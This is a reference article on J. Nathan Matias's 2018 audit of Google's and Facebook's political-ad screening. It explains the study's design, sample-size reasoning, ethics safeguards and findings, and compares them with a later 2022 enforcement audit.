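# J. Nathan Matias's audit of Google's and Facebook's political advertising policies

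## The 2018 political ad rules and how an audit study tests them

In September and October 2018, J. Nathan Matias, Austin Hounsel, Nick Feamster and a small team of volunteers submitted 477 harmless ads to Google and Facebook to see how often the companies would wrongly block them as political. Google blocked none, and Facebook blocked 4.2% of the ads it received. Matias, who studies social technology, was then a researcher at Princeton University and had founded CivilServant, a group that organised behavioural research by citizens on the power of digital platforms.

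Both companies had introduced rules for political ads only a few months before. Buyers now had to prove their identity and location before running an ad about an election or, on Facebook, a contested public issue. To enforce this, each company used a mixture of software, staff and written rules to sort a huge stream of ads into political and non-political. The audit treats that mixture as a single decision-making system because an outsider can see only whether an ad runs.

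### Why the companies restricted political ads

The rules go back to the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran thousands of ads about American politics on Facebook. Many of them named no candidate and focused on race, immigration, terrorism and other subjects that already divided Americans. One campaign promoted a Black Lives Matter rally under the name "Blacktivist". According to ProPublica's *What Facebook’s New Political Ad System Misses*, none of the ads that Facebook traced to Russia carried a notice of who had paid.

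In October 2017, US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required online platforms to keep a public record of every request to buy a political ad. Congress had not passed it two years later. But within days of the proposal, Facebook announced a similar archive of its own, and Google and Twitter followed in 2018. In *Platform ad archives*, Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019) interpret these voluntary measures as an attempt to stave off binding law.

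Facebook also considered banning political ads. Two of its policy directors, Harbath and Satterfield (2018), explained in *Hard Questions* that it decided against a ban because online ads cost less than television or print ads, so a ban would favour incumbents and candidates with more money. Facebook instead allowed the ads but required their buyers to identify themselves.

### What each company required

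Google's rule was narrower than Facebook's. In its policy notice, Google (2018) defined a US election ad as one that features a federal candidate or a current holder of elected federal office, meaning the President, the Vice President and members of Congress. From 31 May 2018, buyers of these ads could apply for verification, which required them to prove their identity, state where they were based and confirm that they were US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The ad had to disclose who was paying for it. Google's *Supporting election integrity through greater advertising transparency* left ads about political issues for later. The rule also left out state politics at first, and it did not cover candidates for governor until Google's *Update to policy on election advertising in the United States (November 2019)* (2019).

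Facebook's rule took effect on 24 May 2018. *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018), by Facebook's director of product management, explains that every election or issue ad in the US now needed a "Paid for by" label. Clicking on the label led to a public archive showing the ad's budget and the age, location and gender of the people who had seen it. Buyers had to verify their identity and location by sending in personal information, including the last four digits of a Social Security number, and then waiting for a letter to arrive at a home address in the United States. A campaign could plan for this delay, but a shop advertising a holiday sale had no reason to know about it until Facebook stopped the ad.

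Facebook went beyond US election law by covering issue ads, which are about a public issue but do not openly support or oppose a candidate. As Harbath and Satterfield acknowledged, no American law or federal agency lists the issues on which advertising needs regulation. To protect free speech, the government had for decades avoided regulating political advertising closely. Facebook therefore worked with the Comparative Agendas Project, a non-partisan research effort that catalogues what governments make policy about, to make its own list of 20 issues. The list included fairly concrete issues, such as abortion, guns, taxes and immigration, and broad ones, such as "health" and "values", that could cover almost anything. Facebook referred to all this in its notices to advertisers as "politics or issues of national importance".

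The rule was supposed to cover an ad about a listed issue only if the ad took a position on it, with the aim of influencing public debate, promoting a ballot measure or electing someone. Education was a listed issue, so the rule covered ads for education reform, but not ads for a university or a scholarship. An immigration lawyer's ad was also exempt unless it argued for immigration reform. These distinctions are sensible but hard to apply quickly, since the two versions of the lawyer's ad might differ by a sentence.

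The difference between the two rules matters for the audit's findings. A Facebook screener could mistake an ad for a national park for an issue ad about the environment. Google had no rule on issue ads in 2018, so this mistake could not happen there.

### Who did the screening

Facebook outlined its screening process, saying it checked an ad's text and images, the audience the buyer had chosen and any outside web page the ad linked to. Software could identify election ads and block them if the buyer wasn't authorised, but it could identify only some issue ads. Facebook expected the software to improve as reviews accumulated. Human reviewers worked from the list of issues. ProPublica reported that Facebook had promised 3,000 to 4,000 content moderators for the task, all from a pool of 20,000 it had already announced. Leerssen and colleagues, relying on the Matias team's reporting, put the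 number of US ad buyers at more than a million a week.

Screening continued after an ad went live, so Facebook could reject an ad before anyone saw it or days into its run. Users could report an unlabelled ad as political. If Facebook agreed, it took the ad down, put it in the archive and barred the buyer from running more political ads until they completed the authorisation process.

The companies disclosed little beyond this. Facebook kept its detailed rules and its instructions to moderators secret, saying that "bad actors" would use them to game the system, and Google was even less open about its methods. Outsiders could not tell how many decisions software made alone, or whether a particular mistake came from a keyword filter, a hurried reviewer or a vague instruction.

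### Too strict, too lax or biased

A system like this can be too strict and wrongly block ads that the company's own policy allows (false positives). It can also be too lax and miss political ads, letting them through without treating them as political (false negatives). The same system can be both too strict and too lax. A crude filter, for example, will stop a harmless ad that contains a flagged word and pass a political ad that avoids it. A system is politically biased if its errors of either kind fall more heavily on one party or ideology. A high error rate does not imply bias, since the errors may fall evenly.

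Within weeks, people began complaining that Facebook was too strict. By 22 June 2018, *Facebook’s Political-Ad Filters are Rejecting Ads for Hair Salons and Daycares* (Kelleher, 2018) had listed salons, restaurants, day-care centres and makers of outdoor clothing among the businesses whose ads Facebook had rejected as political. Leathern conceded that these rejections were mistakes and said Facebook had reversed them.

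In the best-known case, a Walmart store in Beeville, Texas, advertised Bush's beans before the Fourth of July, and Facebook took the ad down because the brand shares its name with two presidents. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Valley News, the same word led Facebook to remove ads for a hair-waxing chain and for a South Dakota lawn-mowing business that had offered to trim bushes. Ads for a vacation Bible school in Clinton, Indiana, and a theatre production in Clinton, Tennessee, ran into similar trouble because of their towns' names. Bloomberg concluded that Facebook's system still relied on crude keyword cues. Facebook replied that its review and enforcement would not be perfect, but that it was important to start.

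In other cases, the ad's subject rather than a politician's name probably triggered the block. News reports in 2018 described Facebook blocking ads from veterans' pages. That September, Jo Brower, who ran a nonprofit in St. Petersburg, Florida, advertised its annual bicycle ride to raise money for disabled veterans, as it had in earlier years. Facebook approved the ad, removed it a few hours later as political, rejected Brower's appeal and charged for the ad anyway. Matias and the team opened their own account of the audit with this story. Part of that account survives in Nextgov's *We Tested Facebook’s Ad Screeners and Some Were Too Strict*.

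On 3 October The Washington Post reported that Facebook had blocked dozens of ads with LGBTQ themes. David Kilmnick, who led the LGBT Network on Long Island, counted about 15 from that organisation alone, and Rough Draft Atlanta's *Facebook blocks LGBTQ-themed ads* (2018) lists a Pride parade, a beach concert and a youth prom among the events they promoted. Facebook's explanations did not agree with one another. According to Engadget's *Facebook's political ad policy also blocked LGBT messages* (2018), the company more than once told complaining advertisers that a mention of LGBT people made an ad a matter of civil rights and hence political. A spokeswoman then said that Facebook had labelled the ads incorrectly, while adding that several of them did take political stances. So even inside the company it was unclear whether the screeners had misapplied the rule or followed it. (The Post's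 report came out when the audit had already been running for sixteen days. It belongs to the same run of complaints but cannot have prompted the design.)

There was also evidence that Facebook's enforcement was too lax. Minutes after Facebook presented its archive, a ProPublica volunteer saw an ad by the Washington State Democratic Party against a Republican congresswoman that was missing from it. ProPublica had given its volunteers a browser extension that collected the political ads they saw. *Facebook’s Screening for Political Ads Nabs News Sites Instead of Politicians* reported that they had sent in 40 ads without the required disclaimer. ProPublica later named Senator Kamala Harris, Uber and the group Alliance Defending Freedom among the buyers of political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

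Bias was the hardest charge to judge from single cases. Blaine Simons, the owner of the lawn-mowing business, guessed at first that Facebook had removed the ad because of the conservative and Christian views on Simons's personal page. A more mundane explanation was that the ad contained the word "bush". Someone who knows of only one blocked ad can't tell which explanation is right, and a newspaper with thirty such ads could do little better without knowing how many comparable ads had run.

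### Why the public archives could not settle it

The archives were large. Edelson, Sakhuja and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, analysed more than 1.3 million ads with political content from Facebook, Google and Twitter. But the archives were limited to ads that had run and that the company had classified as political.

Facebook's archive couldn't be used to calculate what share of non-political ads the company wrongly blocked. That share is the number of wrongly blocked ads divided by the number of non-political ads submitted, and the archive was missing ads from both counts. It included ads that ran for a while before Facebook took them down, so Bloomberg's reporters could find the beans and lawn mower ads. It didn't include ads that Facebook stopped before publication, which is why Hounsel, Matias and colleagues did not use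 the archives, as they explained in *Estimating Publication Rates of Non-Election ads by Facebook and Google*. Corrected errors could also disappear, as the LGBTQ ads did when Facebook admitted its mistake and deleted them from the archive. In 2018 the archive also left out the millions of ordinary ads that passed without trouble. Facebook began to add commercial ads, in less detail, in March 2019.

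A political ad that Facebook does not recognise never enters its political archive, as Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out, so the archive cannot be used to find ads that the screening missed. Google's archive was even narrower, covering only federal election ads when Smith (2018) presented it that August in *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads*.

Even a record of every ad and every decision would not show whether a company is biased. If one candidate's staff know the advertising rules well and the opponent's staff do not, the company will reject more of the opponent's ads, and the record will look like favouritism even though the company has treated both campaigns alike. To rule that out, a researcher has to control which ads are submitted.

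### What an audit study does

An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send a decision-making system a set of controlled requests, vary them systematically and measure the system's errors. The people who submit the requests and record the decisions are called testers. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination. If employers hire fewer people from some group, the hiring figures alone do not show whether the employers discriminated or the applicants differed in some other way.

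The sociologist Devah Pager's hiring experiments show how an audit study works. In the best known, published in 2003, Pager sent pairs of young men to apply in person for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair presented similar schooling and work experience, but one reported a criminal record. They took turns in that role so that neither man's manner or looks could explain the result. Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the rates were 14% and 5%. Since the pairs were alike in other respects, the record was the plausible cause of the gap. The research note *An audit experiment to investigate the “war on cops”*, which used the same method to study possible stigma against police officers, credits the method with reducing two standard weaknesses of discrimination research, namely unmeasured differences between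 people and differences in who applies in the first place.

Matias's team applied the same design to advertising. They submitted test ads to platforms rather than job applications to employers, and recorded whether each ad was allowed to run rather than whether an applicant got a callback. Instead of a criminal record, they varied features such as an ad's topic and the party it might seem to favour. Partly for legal reasons, they wrote only ads that the companies' policies allowed, so the study could measure how often platforms blocked permitted ads and whether those decisions were biased, but not how often they let prohibited ads through.

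Testing ads is simpler than testing hiring in one respect. There is no correct answer about whom an employer should call back, so a single rejection cannot prove discrimination, and the only evidence is a difference in how matched applicants are treated. Ad platforms, however, have written policies. If a platform blocks a test ad as political when its policy permits the ad, that is an error, and the share of test ads wrongly blocked is an error rate. An ad audit can therefore measure both how often a platform makes errors and whether it makes them more often for some ads than for others. It cannot show why the errors happen, because the testers see only the decisions and not the people or software behind them.

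### From class project to journal paper

Hounsel, a doctoral student in computer science, began the audit as coursework for SOC412, a Princeton course on designing field experiments at scale. He developed it with Matias and Feamster, a professor of computer science who was then deputy director of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Atlantic published the team's account of the results in November 2018, within weeks of the last test ad. The researchers put their data and a full report online but withheld details of the software that wrote the ads until the work had been through peer review, because they regarded the software as a contribution to computer science in its own right.

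A preprint followed in February 2021, and the journal version appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. The Atlantic article focused on how often the platforms made mistakes in one election season, but the paper presents the 2018 test mainly as a trial of software that helps researchers run audits too complicated to organise by hand.

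## Designing the test: ads, sample size, testers and legal limits

Before the software generated the test ads and assigned them to testers, the researchers had to decide which mistakes to look for, which features of an ad to vary and how many ads they could afford to post.

### Which mistakes to look for

The audit tested only whether the companies were too strict. To learn whether they were also too lax, testers would have had to post real campaign ads without authorisation and count how many got through. US federal law forbids tax-exempt 501(c)(3) organisations from advertising for a candidate, and the lead researchers worked for one, Princeton. In the project's public repository, citp/mistaken-ad-enforcement, Hounsel and colleagues give this as a reason they placed no ads that endorsed a candidate, even implicitly. Campaign ads would also have exposed the testers to legal risk, and real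 voters would have seen them a few weeks before an election.

Under the tax rule, a charity may take a position on a public issue if it stays out of the contest between candidates, so the university could probably have paid for an ad about gun policy to see whether Facebook missed it. But the tester would have been deliberately breaking Facebook's rule, and the researchers would have been showing voters political messages for the sake of an experiment. They used only ads unrelated to the election.

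This made the audit safe to run, but a company that switched off its screening altogether would get a perfect score.

### Which features to vary

The researchers varied the type of ad, the political side it might seem to favour, the election whose voters it targeted and the country the tester posted it from.

Some ads were for products that shared a name with a candidate, as Bush's beans did with two presidents. The others were for national parks and Veterans Day, which a screener might confuse with political issues. These two types match the two kinds of mistake in the news reports, which were triggered by either a name or a subject.

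To test for political bias, the audit needed ads that appeared to lean left or right. Each product ad shared a name with a candidate, whose party determined the ad's apparent leaning. A screener might mistake a park ad for left-leaning environmental campaigning, or a Veterans Day ad for a right-leaning message about the military. The type of election mattered because Google's rule covered only federal candidates and officeholders, while Facebook's also covered state politics. The tester's location could matter too, since Russian ad buyers had prompted the rules and a company might well be warier of someone paying from abroad.

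Each of these four features had two values, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. The team filled 12 of them on each platform, with about 20 ads in each:

| Type of ad | Apparent leaning | Election | Testers in the US | Testers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Left | State | 20 | 20 |
| Product | Left | Federal | 20 | 20 |
| Product | Right | State | 20 | 20 |
| Product | Right | Federal | 20 | 20 |
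| National park | Left | State | 20 | 20 |
| Veterans Day | Right | State | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **120** | **120** |

That comes to 240 ads per platform, or 480 in all. The testers posted 477 of them. The design omits four cells, the park and Veterans Day ads aimed at federal races, which would have taken another 80 ads per platform. Without them, only the product ads allow a direct comparison of state and federal races.

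Another problem with the plan is that every park ad counted as left-leaning and every Veterans Day ad as right-leaning. If a company blocked more of one than the other, the reason might be the leaning or the subject. Extra federal ads would not have fixed this. The product ads avoid the problem because the same kind of product can share a name with a Democrat or a Republican.

*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), the team's paper, calls this problem dimensional complexity. The more characteristics an audit varies at once, the more test ads it needs. Each added feature with two values doubles the number of cells. Also comparing ads with and without a photograph would have required 32 cells and 640 ads per platform in a full design. Covering all 20 issues on Facebook's list, instead of two subjects, would have taken 800 ads per platform for that part of the study alone,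 even with one leaning per issue and only state races.

The team chose to vary the kinds of ads, the places and the testers, which left fewer ads for each combination. They could instead have posted 240 album ads, all from the United States, and compared 120 ads on the left with 120 on the right, with no other differences between the two groups. But the result would have covered only album ads posted from the United States, and nobody had complained about those in particular. Trying more kinds of ads, places and testers gives an audit more external validity, which is how far its findings hold for cases outside those tested.

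### How the software wrote an ad

A program can apply the same rules to several hundred harmless ads. A person could have written a few dozen by hand, but with several hundred it would be harder to match names to candidates, keep the two parties balanced and use the same style for every group.

To make an album ad, the software took a name, party and race from a list of candidates, searched product data from the electronics retailer Best Buy for a music album with a matching name, and put the album's details into a template. In an illustration not taken from the study, it might match Don Young, a Republican running for re-election to Congress from Alaska that year, by surname with an album by Neil Young. The ad would be an ordinary offer of a record, classed as right-leaning and federal and aimed at voters in Alaska. It would have nothing to do with the election, but a filter searching for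 candidates' names might stop it.

The researchers used a shop's records so the ads offered real products. Invented albums would have given them closer control over the names, but a screener might have rejected those ads because the products did not exist, not because of politics. With real records, though, the names differ in more than party. Some are also common words, and some belong to famous musicians. The researchers could not eliminate all these differences, so they had to rely on them evening out over many ads.

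The park and Veterans Day ads also came from templates, but their starting point was a subject and not a candidate's name. One template promoted a visit to a national park and the other a Veterans Day celebration. Neither asked the reader to support a policy. Veterans Day falls on 11 November, five days after the 2018 election, so organisers had good reason to advertise their events during the campaign. (Whether Facebook's written policy really exempted all of these ads is a question for the results.)

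Templates also make the result less dependent on any one ad, because the details change from ad to ad. If 20 testers all submitted the same park ad, a block might reflect some quirk of that ad. Ads from a template still share a basic form, though, so they vary less than ads written independently by 20 people.

### How many ads to post

Too few test ads, and the audit would probably miss a real difference between groups. Too many, and the volunteers could not have posted them before the election. The team settled on a number by simulating the study before running it, using a method that Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, had developed for the social sciences. It describes a study in four parts, which Blair, Coppock and Humphreys (2023), in *Research Design in the Social Sciences*, later set out at book length:

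- The Model is a set of assumptions about the world. The researchers might assume, for instance, that Facebook wrongly blocks 5% of park ads and no product ads.
- The Inquiry is the question, here the difference between those two rates. Under this Model the right answer is five percentage points.
- The Data strategy covers how the researchers will collect evidence, including how many ads of each kind they will post and from where.
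- The Answer strategy is the calculation that turns the recorded decisions into an answer, such as a statistical test of the difference.

Once all four are written as code, a computer can run the audit thousands of times on simulated data. Each run draws a random set of blocked and approved ads from the Model and applies the Answer strategy to them. The share of runs that detect the difference is the study's statistical power. If the power is too low, the researchers can add more ads or ask a simpler question, and run the simulation again. A textbook formula works for two groups of equal size, but it is harder to apply to a plan with 12 cells and several comparisons, some between groups of unequal size.

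The researchers aimed to detect a difference of five percentage points. Detecting subtler bias would have required more ads than seven people could easily post.

The following estimate of the audit's chance of detecting a real difference is this reference's own and much simpler than the team's simulation. Suppose that a company wrongly blocks 5% of the ads in one group and none in the other, and that testers post 120 ads in each group, the number planned for each side of the comparison between testers at home and abroad. On average the company will block six ads. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the company treated both groups alike, and researchers usually require that probability to be below 5%. If the company blocks five ads, all in the same group, the probability is 6.0%. With six it is 2.9%. So the audit detects the difference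 only if the company blocks at least six ads, which happens about 56% of the time. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, would take about 157 ads per group.

The chance of finding the difference depends heavily on the Answer strategy, here the choice of statistical test. A standard chi-squared test needs only four blocked ads and would find the same difference about 86% of the time. But that test relies on an approximation that works poorly when the company blocks so few ads, so some of the extra power isn't real. Power also depends on the starting rate. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, still five points apart, the exact test would find the difference less than a third of the time, because chance would produce more variation in both groups.

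Single cells are far too small to compare with each other. If a company blocked no ads in one cell of 20, it would have to block at least five (25%) in another cell of 20 before the exact test detected a difference. The design works only when the researchers combine cells, for example by comparing all the left-leaning ads with all the right-leaning ones.

### Who posted the ads

Seven US citizens, some living in the United States and some abroad, posted the ads over 23 days. They belonged to what the team described in Nextgov as an "eight-person human audit team", which included academics, a librarian and a law student. Each tester had to post about 68 ads on average, or three a day. They used their own accounts and pages, and some of those abroad paid in foreign currency and gave foreign addresses.

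The audit relied on volunteers' accounts rather than simulated accounts run by software. Simulated accounts would have removed the limit on labour, but the platforms prohibit fake accounts and try to detect them. If a company had blocked an ad because it distrusted the account, the data would have made this look like an error in applying its political ad policy. Simulated accounts would also have needed a believable history and a working means of payment. The volunteers already had both, and their accounts resembled those of the small advertisers who had complained.

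Using seven real people limited the test to a few accounts, and accounts differ in age, past activity and the pages attached to them. The 120 ads per platform from abroad came from only some of the seven, so one unusual account could shift the comparison between countries. The researchers learn less about testers abroad from 30 ads by one person than they would from 30 ads by 30 people. The calculation above treats every ad as independent, so it overstates how much they could learn from the sample.

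None of the testers sought authorisation to run political ads. Facebook required a home address in the United States, which testers abroad could not easily have supplied, and, as Nieman Lab reported, photo ID. Authorisation would also have made the test less useful for testers in the United States, because the shops and community groups that had complained were not authorised. An authorised tester could have run an ad wrongly judged to be political by adding a "Paid for by" label, which would have hidden the harm the team wanted to measure and made the tester's name public. The audit therefore does not show how the platforms treated authorised buyers.

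Each ad had a budget of one unit of the tester's currency a day for 48 hours, so the full set of 477 could have cost at most 954 units. The small budget also limited how many people saw the ads. Facebook sometimes acted only after users reported an ad, and an ad with few viewers attracts few reports, so the testers probably saw less of this kind of enforcement than a larger advertiser would. The 48-hour period was long enough to catch a late removal like that of Jo Brower's bicycle ride ad, which a single check at the moment of approval would have missed, but not a removal in the following week.

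Software generated the ads and assigned them so that each cell of the design would fill as planned. Testers then followed written placement guides, one for Google and one for Facebook. They entered each ad by hand, chose the audience and budget, and recorded what the company did. People also designed the templates, selected the data sources and decided which political leaning each subject had. Automating the writing made the complicated design manageable, but it did not make the ads any quicker to post. The paper acknowledges that sample size and the volunteers' capacity still limited the audit.

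### Safeguards for the findings and the public

Readers may suspect that researchers studying political bias went looking for a particular result. With four features to compare, the researchers could also find a difference by chance. If no real differences existed and each of four independent tests had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. Choosing tests after seeing the data can raise that chance further.

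To avoid presenting an unexpected pattern as a planned test, the team pre-registered its analysis. It filed the plan publicly on the Open Science Framework, an online service for research records, before collecting any data. Hounsel and colleagues state that they followed the plan fully except for fixing one bug, which they marked in the code. Pre-registration does not make up for having too few ads, which would still leave the test weak.

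The repository allows others to check the work. It contains the code for the power simulation and the analysis, the placement guides, the decisions the testers recorded, and the file that generated the written report, with the formula behind each number. Anyone may reuse the material if they credit the team and share their own version on the same terms, but the codebook explaining the recorded data is available only on request. The repository also lists a folder of code for generating ads, although the team at first withheld details of the software.

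The ethics board ruled that the study was outside its remit. American boards of this kind oversee research on human subjects, but the audit measured how a company's system treated ads. The researchers therefore had to set their own limits. They discussed the risks repeatedly among themselves and with outside advisers, and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic gave them legal advice on the design.

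Voters were most likely to be affected without knowing it. Even a harmless ad could influence someone who mistook it for a campaign message, so the team balanced ads that might seem to lean left with ads that might seem to lean right. The moderators who reviewed the ads had not agreed to take part either. Hounsel and colleagues warn that the findings describe the whole system's average performance and should never be read as a judgement on any individual worker.

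## Reading the results: which ads were blocked and what the numbers show

Facebook blocked ten of the 238 test ads it received between 17 September and 10 October 2018. Nine of the ten promoted a national park or a Veterans Day parade. Google published all 239 of its ads. Grouped by type of ad, the counts in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* come to this:

| Type of ad | Blocked by Facebook | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Blocked by Google | 95% confidence interval |
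|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National park | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 8.7% to 32.0% | 0 of 40 | 0% to 8.8% |
| Veterans Day | 2 of 41 | 4.9% | 1.3% to 16.1% | 0 of 41 | 0% to 8.6% |
| Album | 1 of 157 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.5% | 0 of 158 | 0% to 2.4% |
| **All** | **10 of 238** | **4.2%** | **2.3% to 7.6%** | **0 of 239** | **0% to 1.6%** |

Facebook also blocked one album ad because the cover showed too much skin. The ad ran after the tester replaced the picture, and the team did not count the initial block as political.

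The intervals are this reference's own calculations, using the Wilson method, which the researchers also used. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. The usual textbook formula fails when a company blocks nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width even though blocking 0 of 40 ads doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Wilson's upper limit is then z² ÷ (n + z²), where n is the number of ads and z is 1.96. For Google's 40 park ads, that is 3.84 ÷ 43.84, or 8.8%, so the results are just compatible with a true error rate of one park ad in twelve.

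The overall rate of 4.2% depends heavily on the mix of ads. Two-thirds of the Facebook ads were for albums, which Facebook almost never blocked. With the same error rates and equal numbers of each type of ad, the overall rate would have been 7.7%. The researchers say their figure does not represent all advertising on Facebook.

Only one album ad was blocked, which is surprising after the Bush's beans story. This suggests that by autumn Facebook was not routinely blocking ads that contained a candidate's surname. But the albums matched candidates for Congress and governor, many of them little known, so Facebook could still have been using a crude filter for presidents' names that caught none of these ads.

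### One template, different decisions

The clearest result is that Facebook published 89% of the park and parade ads but 99% of the album ads. A gap this large would have been very unlikely if Facebook had treated the two groups alike (p = 0.005). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but the gap is too wide to attribute to a lucky choice of test. Its exact size is uncertain because Facebook blocked only one album ad. The odds of a block (blocked ads divided by published ones) were about 19 times higher for park and parade ads, with an interval from about 2 to 156.

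It is less certain that parks fared worse than parades. The table shows 7 of 40 park ads blocked against 2 of 41 parade ads, but Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 9% for a split at least that uneven, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Facebook was also inconsistent within a single type of ad. The park ads differed in wording only by the park's name, yet Facebook published 33 and blocked seven. It published 39 parade ads and blocked two. Something other than the template's wording must have caused the difference. It could have been the park's name or photograph, the linked web page, the tester's account, or the reviewer or software that handled the ad. The cause can't be determined from the audit, and an advertiser could not have predicted the outcome from reading Facebook's policy.

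### Were the blocks really errors?

The test ads were less bland than "an ad for a national park" suggests. The park template urged people to visit "before it's destroyed by climate change", under the heading "Don't forget about nature". The parade template asked readers to respect the military and not to forget the troops. Axios' *Facebook rolls out issue ads policy* (2018) lists the 20 issues the policy covered, which included "environment" and "military".

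To count as political, an ad had to address a listed subject and take a position on it with a political aim. The ad with the climate slogan asks the reader to visit a park and supports no law, candidate or ballot measure. On that reading, it is more like the university ad that Facebook's policy exempted than the education reform ad that the policy covered. One could argue that the slogan still takes a political position, because it states as fact something that American politicians dispute, in alarming terms and weeks before an election. The parade ads are easier to defend as nonpolitical, because hardly anyone in American politics opposes respecting the troops.

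The researchers answered this objection by pointing out that they had consulted several US election lawyers when designing the ads, and that Facebook had reversed both of the blocks they appealed. The reversals are good evidence because Facebook wrote the rule, but they cover only two ads out of ten, and a second reviewer may have been more lenient than the first.

A stronger reply is that Facebook treated ads with the climate slogan inconsistently. It missed 33 political ads if the slogan made an ad political, or wrongly blocked seven harmless ones if it didn't. That is at least seven mistakes in 40, unless the photographs or linked pages justified the different treatment. The team had tried to prevent that by linking to pages about places and upcoming events and avoiding government news.

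The objection does limit the 17.5% error rate, which applies only to park ads with a slogan about imminent destruction. The researchers present it as the rate for ads for government websites, but few park services would use such a slogan. Running the same ads without the slogan would have shown how much of the rate was due to the words "climate change".

### The test for political bias

The team reported no evidence of political bias but warned that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Facebook blocked 7 of 119 ads that looked left-leaning (5.9%) and 3 of 119 that looked right-leaning (2.5%). If Facebook had treated both sides alike, a split at least this uneven would still have occurred by chance about a third of the time. The odds of a block were 2.4 times higher for left-leaning ads, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 9.6. The data are therefore compatible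 with a modest bias against the right, no bias, or a severe bias against the left.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the design tied each ad's political leaning to its subject. The seven blocked left-leaning ads are the seven park ads, and the word "climate" may have triggered the blocks.

The album ads give a cleaner test. Facebook blocked none of the 79 albums that shared a name with a Democrat and one of the 78 that shared a name with a Republican. These counts rule out a large bias triggered by candidates' names. By this reference's calculation, Facebook's block rate for Republican names was at most about seven percentage points higher than for Democratic names, and at most about three and a half points lower. But a bias well within those limits could still matter, because Facebook almost never blocked album ads.

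The comparison between state and federal elections has a similar flaw, because every park and parade ad was in the state group. Facebook blocked 9 of 160 ads aimed at state races and 1 of 78 aimed at federal races. Among album ads alone, it blocked 0 of 79 for state races and 1 of 78 for federal races.

### Testers at home and abroad

Facebook blocked 8 of the 120 ads posted from the United States and 2 of the 118 posted by Americans abroad, who used foreign banks and paid in Canadian dollars or pounds. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.08), and the results do not suggest that Facebook was warier of buyers abroad or treated foreign currency as a warning sign.

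Only six people posted the Facebook ads, about 40 each, so a single distrusted American account could have produced most of the gap.

Shared accounts also make the intervals above too narrow. Suppose that decisions on ads from the same account have a correlation of 0.05, a modest figure chosen only for illustration. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.95, so the 238 ads provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. The interval for Facebook's overall rate then widens from 2.3%–7.6% to roughly 1.5%–11%. The comparison between ad types is probably less affected, provided that each tester posted several types. But testers used a separate Facebook page for each type, so if Facebook blocked an ad because it was suspicious of the page, the decision could still look like a reaction to the ad's subject.

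The researchers acknowledge other limits to the test. It did not include ads for news articles or LGBTQ events, both of which featured in the complaints of 2018. Facebook may also have scrutinised ads with larger budgets either more or less closely.

### What Google's zero means

Google's record has at least three possible explanations, and the researchers did not choose between them. Google may have applied its rule more accurately than Facebook did. Its rule may have been too narrow for most of these ads to trigger it. Or Google may have done little screening.

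Google's narrower rule explains much of the difference between the companies' results. It left out issue ads and races for governor, so only 79 of the test ads resembled ads the rule covered. These were ads for albums that shared a surname with a federal candidate. Google blocked none of them, which puts its error rate for such ads between 0% and 4.6%. Facebook blocked 1 of 78. The companies performed about equally well on these ads, where their rules were most alike.

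There may also have been little enforcement. The paper cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Google had failed to apply its restrictions to some ads by major candidates.

### A larger audit, and why its numbers look so different

Two years after the ad test, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues studied Facebook's errors in both directions in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). From July 2020 to February 2021, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Facebook pages instead of submitting ads of their own. Each page had run at least one ad that was declared or detected as political. The team revisited each ad after 14 days to see whether Facebook had taken it down for lacking a disclaimer.

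Facebook detected 72,678 undeclared ads as political and missed 116,963 others, 61% more than it detected. The team looked only at pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and similar groups, whose ads must all carry a disclaimer, so that it could count missed ads without judging each one. The true number of missed ads is therefore likely to be higher.

To find out how many of the detections were right, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 from the United States. They judged 55% to be non-political and 22% political, and could not agree on the remaining 23%. Most of the disputes were about social issues, where the labellers could not tell whether an ad sought to influence public opinion. Environmental ads were especially difficult, with the labellers agreeing that four were political and failing to agree on 13. This matters for the park ads, because a hurried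 reviewer was unlikely to settle such cases consistently if three specialists with time to discuss the policy could not.

The larger study's breakdown of non-political ads also supports the audit. Of the 166 in the sample, Le Pochat and colleagues attributed only six to a false keyword match, such as the shop name "Mayors". The largest group was 73 ordinary commercial ads, and it was often unclear why Facebook had flagged them.

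Matias's team found that Facebook blocked 4.2% of harmless ads, while Le Pochat and colleagues found that 55% of the ads Facebook flagged were harmless. These percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't show that Facebook had become thirteen times worse. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 undeclared ads, of which 1,000 are political and 99,000 are harmless. If it flags 810 of the political ads and 990 of the harmless ones, 55% of the 1,800 flagged ads are harmless, but the platform has wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ads.

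Their data also allow a rough estimate of the second rate. They estimated 40,191 wrong detections worldwide, assuming the American error rate held everywhere. That is about 0.14%, or one in 740, of the nearly 30 million ads that nobody had declared as political. This rate is far below 4.2%, partly because most of those ads were nothing like the test ads, which the Matias team had designed to be confusing.

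The two studies also cover different stages of screening, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. Facebook stopped the ten test ads before publication, while Le Pochat and colleagues could only see ads that had passed the first review and were already running.

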